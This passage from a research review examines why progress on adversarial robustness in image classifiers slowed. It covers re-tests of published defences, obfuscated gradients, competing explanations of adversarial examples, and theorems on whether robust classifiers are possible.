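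Improvements also tend to raise clean and robust accuracy together. Singh and colleagues changed only the first layers of a small vision transformer and gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy and 4.1 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images. One Swin-B network scores 75.3% on clean images and 38.8% under AutoAttack, while another of the same design and size scores 79.1% and 53.1%.

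Correcting every mistake on ordinary images would not close the gap on CIFAR-10 either. Those mistakes make up only about a quarter of the record network's failures under attack, so without them its robust accuracy would be at most 80%.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is a better explanation for why few people use robust networks. Bai and colleagues write that robust models are rarely deployed and that commercial services remain vulnerable, and Bai's 2023 paper attributes this to the loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2020, because most inputs to a real system are ordinary and attacks are rare. These are researchers' impressions, and none of the three papers includes a survey of companies.

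A rough calculation assumes that an ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 record network then makes fewer mistakes overall than the best ordinary classifier only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. On ImageNet, the threshold is about one input in six. Few systems face that many attacks, but a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold.

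## How much work went into defences that failed or barely moved the score?

Nearly every CIFAR-10 record came from adversarial training, but researchers have published many other defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said the field had produced over nine thousand papers in ten years, presumably including papers on attacks and theory. If most of the defences didn't work, or gained too little to matter, misdirected effort might explain part of the slowdown.

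### Re-tests of published defences

By 2017, many groups were trying to detect and reject adversarial images instead of trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They first attacked the classifier alone, and six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector and wrote a new loss function to fool it. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

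One of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, adds an extra class to the classifier for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and its extra class together, they succeeded on every image, with changes only about 10% larger in L2 norm than those needed to fool an undefended network.

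Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested the defences in all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were useless to an attacker, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, used forms of adversarial training. Because the sample included every such paper, seven out of nine is a fair failure rate for defences of this kind at that year's conference.

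In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested published models with AutoAttack. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART*, a survey combined with a testing toolkit, that this often lowered the reported accuracy by more than ten points.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team picked thirteen defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without any new techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The team chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate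 for the field, but it does show that defences tested against adaptive attacks could still fail.

Several of these defences add a component to adversarial training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255, and the last column shows roughly what adversarial training achieves without the component.

| Defence | Designers' score | Score under a better attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
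| Thermometer encoding (2018) | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
| ME-Net (2019) | about 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| Mixup Inference (2020) | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Three of the four defences left the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have. The added component probably also weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned from weak adversarial examples and did not learn to resist strong ones.

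### Why a broken defence can look robust

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails if that gradient is zero or points the wrong way, even if an adversarial image lies well within the radius. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and identify three causes, each of which an attacker can work around.

Some defences contain steps that have no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up as the value rises, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the value don't change the row, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by running the real defence forwards but calculating the gradient as if the step were a smooth ramp, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence only cleans up the image before classifying it, the attacker can often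 calculate the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found flat steps with sudden jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient at any point gives only the slope of that step, so they averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image to recover the overall slope. This reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 0.16%.

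Randomness is another obstacle to attacks, because a gradient calculated for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

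Long computations also make gradients hard to use, because the gradient is a product of many factors and tends to shrink to nothing or blow up. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to change each picture, pixel by pixel, into a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought a direct attack impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through these steps and lowered the accuracy to 9%.

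They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. But Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list can't prove a defence sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test. They focus on defences that inject random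 noise into the network, which often owe most of their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

### Failures since AutoAttack

In his 2024 talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference. The classifier had 92% clean accuracy. When he ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack minimised the loss instead of maximising it, and accuracy fell to 5%. He called this an "n equals 1 anecdote", and it is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but it shows that the conference's reviewers could miss an obvious warning sign six years after Athalye and colleagues had published their warning signs. Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether a defence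 for image classifiers works.

Diffusion-based purification is a larger case, because many groups worked on it. These defences use a diffusion model to remove the attacker's changes from an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and had used only one random run per image. With both errors corrected, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs. Talluri adds that another group independently reached the same conclusion.

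In another 2025 study that Talluri covers, Li and colleagues found that even TRADES, a mainstream method, can obscure gradients with some choices of batch size, learning rate and β.

Three entries near the top of RobustBench lost points when tested with a stronger attack than AutoAttack. Each adds a component to an existing adversarially trained network. Two use MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of the network's internal signals from their average. The third adds a neural ODE block, a layer that transforms its input by solving a differential equation.

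| Entry | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Same network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on the network of Peng and colleagues | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 DeepMind network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Under stronger attacks, every modified network had lower robust accuracy than the network it started from. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with BPDA. The one on the neural ODE included adversarial images made for the original DeepMind network, which also fooled the modified one. The additions therefore seem to have made adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find without making the networks more robust. The neural ODE entry's clean accuracy is, however, 1.5 points higher than the original's.

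### The dispute over multi-resolution ensembles

He, Wei and colleagues found in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that combining several weak defences gives little more protection than each one alone. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more ambitious combination, a classifier that views the image at several resolutions and pools predictions from many of its own layers. That November, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack had cut its accuracy to almost zero, and attributed its apparent strength to masked gradients.

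Their attack contained a mistake, which Fort explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's attacked image instead of from the original. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the error in December 2024, although neither statement that Fort quotes concedes that the defence works.

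Fort then ran an attack that stayed within the limit and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this result preliminary, and he tested a stronger version of the defence than the demonstration model that Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. He also argues that some successful attacks alter what the picture shows. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the classifier that an attacked house was a road and an attacked sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, because the test used only two pictures and a short list of possible answers.

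The published claim of near-zero accuracy was unsound because it relied on changes far outside the radius. The defence still isn't strong, since one of its designers found an accuracy just above 20%, which is an upper bound and less than half of the 42.66% record for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench. The episode also shows that attack papers need the same checking as defence papers, even when experienced people write them.

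### Could AI agents do the checking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. Software agents built on language models might change that, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack. Talluri reports that in a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, the best agent broke 75% of the defences when the tasks resembled security competition exercises, but only 13% when it had to work with the real code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably break more.

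Talluri's own toolkit is more conventional. It screens a defence for signs of obscured gradients, then chooses from more than 50 existing attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged were flagged correctly. A tool like this should catch repeats of known errors, but the thirteen defences of 2020 had mostly been tested against standard attacks already. Researchers broke each one with a loss function or gradient-estimation method tailored to it.

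### Small gains on small networks

Much recent work avoids these errors and reports AutoAttack scores, but those scores are far below the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module, A3, that rescales a network's internal signals. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small guide network alongside the main one, and the main network learns to give the same outputs under attack as the guide gives on ordinary images. Neither uses extra training images, so the last column below gives the best RobustBench score for the same network design without them.

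| Method | Network | Baseline | With the method | Best listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 (2026) | ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 47.28% | 52.48% |
| A3 (2026) | WideResNet-34-10 | 48.18% | 51.62% | 58.04% |
| AdaGAT (2025) | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.23% | 53.87% | 58.04% |

The two best listed scores date from 2022. The gains of 1.6 to 3.4 points are larger than the random variation between training runs, but the choice of baseline affects them as much as the method does. The baseline for the A3 rows is plain adversarial training, which Gonçalves and colleagues measured at 48.18% on WideResNet-34-10. Liu and colleagues list 51.69% for plain adversarial training on the same design, and Wu, Xia and Wang measured 52.60% in 2020. The difference between the two recent baselines is slightly larger than the gain from A3, and the 2020 network beats A3's improved score without any module.

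The AdaGAT baseline is an earlier method that uses a guide network. In the same comparison, TRADES scores 53.40%, about half a point below AdaGAT, a difference close to the noise. The comparison omits adversarial weight perturbation, which reached 56.17% on this design in 2020.

Gonçalves and colleagues also re-tested seven earlier add-on modules, published between 2021 and 2026. On WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training, four scored below the network without any module, and the best module gained 0.92 points. The researchers used the official code and recommended settings, but people re-testing a competing method may not get the best results from it. If the results are right, most of the work on such modules over those five years added almost nothing to the score.

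Weaker attacks make the gains look larger. A3 raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 9.5 points against 20 steps of PGD, but by 3.0 points against AutoAttack. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an older method that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary had the highest score under PGD (59.54%) and the lowest under AutoAttack (40.30%). These gaps suggest part of the gain comes from hindering PGD, and another attack adapted to A3 might reduce the gain further.

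Small networks are useful for comparing defences because each run takes little compute. One A3 run on WideResNet-34-10 takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs by Bartoldson and colleagues' rule for estimating compute, and the 2024 record run took nearly 800 times as much. The smaller scale let Gonçalves and colleagues report scores for 162 combinations of module, training method, network and dataset. With a record-sized network, such a comparison would take too much compute, and the effect of a new idea would be hard to separate from the effects of extra data and longer training. Brooks and colleagues also used a small network, starting from a simple loss that pushes decision boundaries away from the images and adding the parts of the more complicated DyART one at a time to see which mattered.

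This argument holds only if a gain on a small network carries over to a large one trained on plenty of data. Often it doesn't. For example, extra photographs removed most of the benefit of adversarial weight perturbation. Researchers could check for this with less compute by training small networks on synthetic images. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained a network of ResNet-18 size on 100 million of them and reached 58.50% robust accuracy, more than any WideResNet-34-10 on RobustBench trained without extra images.

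### How much of the slowdown was wasted effort?

Broken defences don't fit the timing of the slowdown, because progress slowed after they had become rarer, at least among the defences that RobustBench accepts. The record rose fastest between 2017 and 2020, when re-tests were finding widespread failures. In the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, 19 of the 98 defended networks rank below the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Five of the 19 had other goals, such as faster training, smaller networks or a proof of robustness. The other 14 all date from 2019 and 2020, and five of them keep less than 10% accuracy under attack. Since then, researchers have usually run AutoAttack before submitting a model, so fewer broken defences reach the table.

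Careful work slowed as well. Carlini anticipated the objection that he was judging the field by its worst papers, and answered by showing that the best scores had levelled off too. Those scores come from adversarially trained networks that have withstood repeated attacks. Progress without extra training images also nearly stopped after 2020, although many competent groups worked in that setting.

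Incremental work used resources that could have gone elsewhere. By the same compute rule, the 54 combinations that Gonçalves and colleagues tested with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would take about 10²⁰ FLOPs if each needed a full training run. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that spending the same amount on one well-proportioned network with good synthetic images would give a robust accuracy of roughly 70%. But that network would not have set a record in 2026 or taught researchers anything new.

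Wasted effort therefore probably explains only a small part of the slowdown in the record, and more of why thousands of papers produced so few usable defences. It may have mattered most between 2021 and early 2023, when the record did not improve until Wang and colleagues tried a better image generator. If more people had worked on training data, they might have found that improvement sooner, though it also depended on diffusion models that had only recently become good enough.

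## Do we know why small perturbations fool networks?

So many defences may have failed because their designers did not know why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers still have no consensus on the cause, more than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered. Experiments support at least four explanations. If not knowing the cause held defences back, finding it should eventually lead to better ones.

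### Many tiny changes that add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or overfitting. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued the opposite, that networks are too close to linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Within an L-infinity radius ε, an attacker does the most damage by moving every value by ε in the direction that its weight favours. For n values and an average weight size of m, the score then changes by

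$$w\cdot\delta = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a radius of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.05 (chosen only for illustration), changing one value moves the score by only about 0.0016. Changing every value in the direction that raises the score increases it by 4.8. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, this is enough to take the probability from 12% to 94%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.09, so random noise does little harm.

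The effect is easy to confirm in a linear classifier. One that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after a one-step attack, although at a much larger radius of 0.25. Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, if the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a deep network and a simple linear one both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

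If linearity is the cause, less linear networks should resist attacks better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre. These mislabelled 55.4% of attacked digits, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Deeper versions that were nonlinear enough to resist attacks could not fit the training data. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) pushed ordinary networks into a saturated state, where a unit's output barely changes with its input. Saturated units have gradients near zero, so any apparent robustness may come from obfuscated gradients. No record holder on RobustBench works this way.

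Later tests counted against the linearity explanation. Many common networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version were in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. PGD also improves on attacks that take one large step, which it could not do if networks were linear within the perturbation radius.

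The linear account has still contributed more to defence than any rival explanation. It led to the fast gradient sign method, which made adversarial training practical, and nearly every record defence uses adversarial training. But adversarial training worked well only after Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD, which does not assume that the loss is linear within the radius.

### Patterns that people don't use

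Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that some of these patterns are real properties of the data but so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. In their definition, a feature f turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

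$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Non-robust features, such as the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem, meet the first condition but not the second.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
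2. For each training image they picked a target class at random and made a small perturbation that caused the network to predict it.
3. They gave the perturbed image the target class as its label, so a picture that plainly shows a cat might carry the label "truck".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

In a second version, every image in a class received the same wrong label. If every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns what a person sees will call real cats deer and score badly on the test. Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes.

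| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain information about the target classes that also holds for ordinary photographs. The result was similar for transfer, where one network's adversarial examples fool another. Of five other network designs trained on such images, those that learned most from the images were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

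Critics have narrowed the conclusion without overturning the experiment. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from robust features leaking into the perturbations. The second version is less open to this objection, because its robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can also have other causes.

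Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call attacks that use no feature of the data "adversarial bugs". To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. A perturbation that hardly changes the copies' output probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network. Such perturbations are fragile. After the random flips, crops and other alterations used in training, the network correctly classified about 86% of the images built to be non-transferable, but still misclassified about 95% of ordinary PGD images. At small radii, many successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs, while at larger radii most used features. Adversarial training protected against both, so its success doesn't show which weakness matters more.

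Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, removing them would also remove information that people use.

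The explanation suggests defending networks by removing the non-robust features from the data and training as usual. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by altering unrelated images until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to them as it did to the real training images. Ordinary training on these altered images gave some robustness. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. The method also needs a network that is already robust, so even a perfect version would mainly copy that network's robustness.

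### More concepts than dimensions

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each concept a network stores as a direction in the space of its internal signals. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This usually works because most concepts are absent from any given image. Reading off concept j gives

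$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where h is the layer's signal, a is the strength of a concept and v its direction. The sum is interference from the other concepts. An attacker can activate many unrelated concepts slightly, choosing them so that their overlaps all push j the same way. This is the sum from the linear account again, applied to what the network stores instead of to pixels, and it would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

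Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on tiny networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% to 10% of the time, because a network packs in more features when each is rare. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to L2 attacks. Vulnerability dipped, however, when features sat in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is.

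They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in networks given the same kind of data. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet versions of ResNet-18. These autoencoders rewrite a network's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The signals of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition. But robust networks differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and simpler signals would also be easier to reconstruct. PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks raised it only to 128.

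Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made the prediction more exact in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). For a small linear classifier with fewer internal dimensions than classes, they derived the best L2 attack from the directions the network assigns to its classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula (1 is a perfect match), while random perturbations had a similarity of zero. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Vision transformers with an artificially narrow layer showed similar patterns on real images. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but that vulnerability can also arise without it.

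If reducing superposition uses up capacity, robust networks should need to be larger. Larger networks do hold the records for robustness, but they gain little from their size without extra training images, so lack of capacity can't be the main limit when training data is limited. Neither superposition study offers a defence, and reducing superposition directly is still untested in networks of useful size.

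### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues look at the full set of images that a network assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as every possible image to which it gives a probability above 90% of being a cat. To sample this set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the cat probability, stopping once it passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio:

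$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. Samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in others have d = 3. A second measure uses the distances between neighbouring samples, but it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is large.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. On ImageNet the figures were more than 130,000 and about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it, and a small change can move the picture into that region.

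They make the argument precise by treating the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is then about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10, this distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for one that fills the space. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, however, while the longest change allowed at 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The toy model therefore gives the right trend but does not by itself explain why such small perturbations succeed.

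The prediction for real networks held across 18 RobustBench models. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions occupied and the further they lay from random points. The most robust models had a participation ratio of about 250, which is still 25 times that of photographs. In Peng and colleagues' network, which has 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions, deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140), were recognisable pictures. Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy all looked like noise.

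The measurement may be partly circular. A network that is easy to fool needs only a tiny adjustment to the starting noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise, and a million images of pure noise would also have a participation ratio of about 3,060. A high dimension could therefore be a symptom of vulnerability instead of its cause. The human baseline is also uncertain, because Salvatore and colleagues estimated it from photographs, and people recognise blurred, noisy and drawn cats too. Experiments on human vision would give a better baseline.

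Salvatore and colleagues propose lowering the dimension to make networks more robust, but none of the 18 models was explicitly trained to lower it. Until someone tries this, their account describes what adversarial training does but doesn't improve on it.

### Would an agreed explanation have prevented the slowdown?

Researchers can't easily tell which explanation is right by studying adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training seems to reduce superposition, the dimension of class regions and reliance on non-robust features at once. The explanations also overlap. Gorton and Lewis, for example, interpret the success of training on mislabelled images as the effect of interfering features that are useful in themselves. A decisive test would change one suspected cause in a real network without adversarial training and measure robustness with AutoAttack. Training on "robustified"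 images comes closest, but it failed to produce robustness at 8/255.

Lack of understanding also does not explain the slowdown well. Researchers had no agreed theory between 2017 and 2020 either, when the CIFAR-10 record rose fastest, and the later gains from synthetic images and larger networks did not depend on settling the cause. A better theory might have led to a different kind of defence, unless robustness has a hard limit of the kind some theorems describe. So far, though, explanations have mostly followed gains in robust accuracy rather than driven them.

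## Do theorems rule out robust classifiers?

Some theorems show that any classifier with even a small error rate must be vulnerable, and others show that a robust classifier needs far more examples, computation or weights than an ordinary one. Either kind of limit could explain the slowdown even if the research was sound. But every proof, including that of Tsipras and colleagues on clean accuracy, makes assumptions about the data, so it applies to CIFAR-10 only if photographs meet those assumptions.

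### Why errors can lie near almost every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem with two classes. Points in one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and points in the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. They proved that, whatever the classifier, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about

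$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution (a bell curve). For example, 99% of the distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the distance is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10 of the radius.

The distance is so short because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. The pole is at height 1 above the equator, but only 1% of the sphere lies higher than 0.10.

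A classical result in geometry shows that, among error regions of the same size, a round cap is the farthest away on average. A cap centred on a pole and covering 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of 0.10, so a typical point near the equator needs to rise by only that much to enter it. Random points on the sphere are much further apart. In a sample of 10,000, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

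The distance grows only slowly as errors become rarer. By the formula, doubling it to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but a PGD search still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and nearly all were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

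The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. One of the three designs, whose units square their inputs, can represent the correct boundary exactly. With 50 million training points, it learned to make no mistakes. With one million, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were wrong, and it had adversarial examples.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust solution to the same problem. The solution links every pair of points closer than a threshold just above √2, the typical distance between two points on the inner sphere. Nearly all the inner points link up, while the outer points are too far apart to link. A feature built from these links takes one value on almost all of the inner sphere and another on almost all of the outer sphere. A classifier trained on this feature is nearly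 perfect even under attack, so even for spheres, the theorem doesn't show that robust classifiers are impossible.

The same argument works for any distribution in which small regions expand quickly. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, state the general bound as

$$\text{error under attack} \;\ge\; \min_{E:\,P(E)\ge\alpha} P(E_\epsilon)$$

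Here α is the classifier's clean error, E is a region that contains at least that share of the data, and E_ε is E plus everything within ε of it. The right-hand side is the smallest share of the data that E_ε can contain. It approaches 1 for many textbook distributions, such as uniform data on spheres (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026), but may be much smaller for photographs.

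### From spheres to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument closer to images. An image with n colour values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to some class. They proved that a random image from that class is either mislabelled already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

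$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

U is the highest density the class reaches, compared with images spread evenly over the whole cube. For pure random noise, U is 1, and the probability is at least 93% at the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

U is enormous for photographs because they fill only a tiny part of the cube. If the colour values in a class were independent and each covered 99% of its range, U would be (1/0.99) to the power 3,072, or about 10¹³. The bound would then be above zero only for radii greater than about 2.1, four times the usual L2 radius. Real photographs are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

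In L-infinity the theorem is weaker still. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even for pure noise, so it guarantees nothing. Even a simple classifier can resist most attacks of this size on noise images. Suppose it ignores all but one of an image's 3,072 colour values and answers according to whether that value is above or below 0.5. An attacker who can move each value by 0.031 changes the answer only when the chosen value is already that close to 0.5, which is true of about 6% of noise images. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples nearly match their bound, so a better proof couldn't improve the bound much.

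Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that images with more pixels are harder to defend. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of four identical pixels gives four times as many dimensions. They proved that the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier exactly doubles, and so does the length of the image, so the problem is no harder. Digits enlarged this way have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but adversarially trained networks were far more robust on the digits. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which spread over more of the cube. They suspect that this variety lowers the true limit on robustness for CIFAR-10, although they could not calculate that limit.

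Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that images come from a generator that turns a list of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, into a picture. A small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. When the lists are long, most of them lie close to the boundary between any two classes, and the generator turns these short distances into small changes to images.

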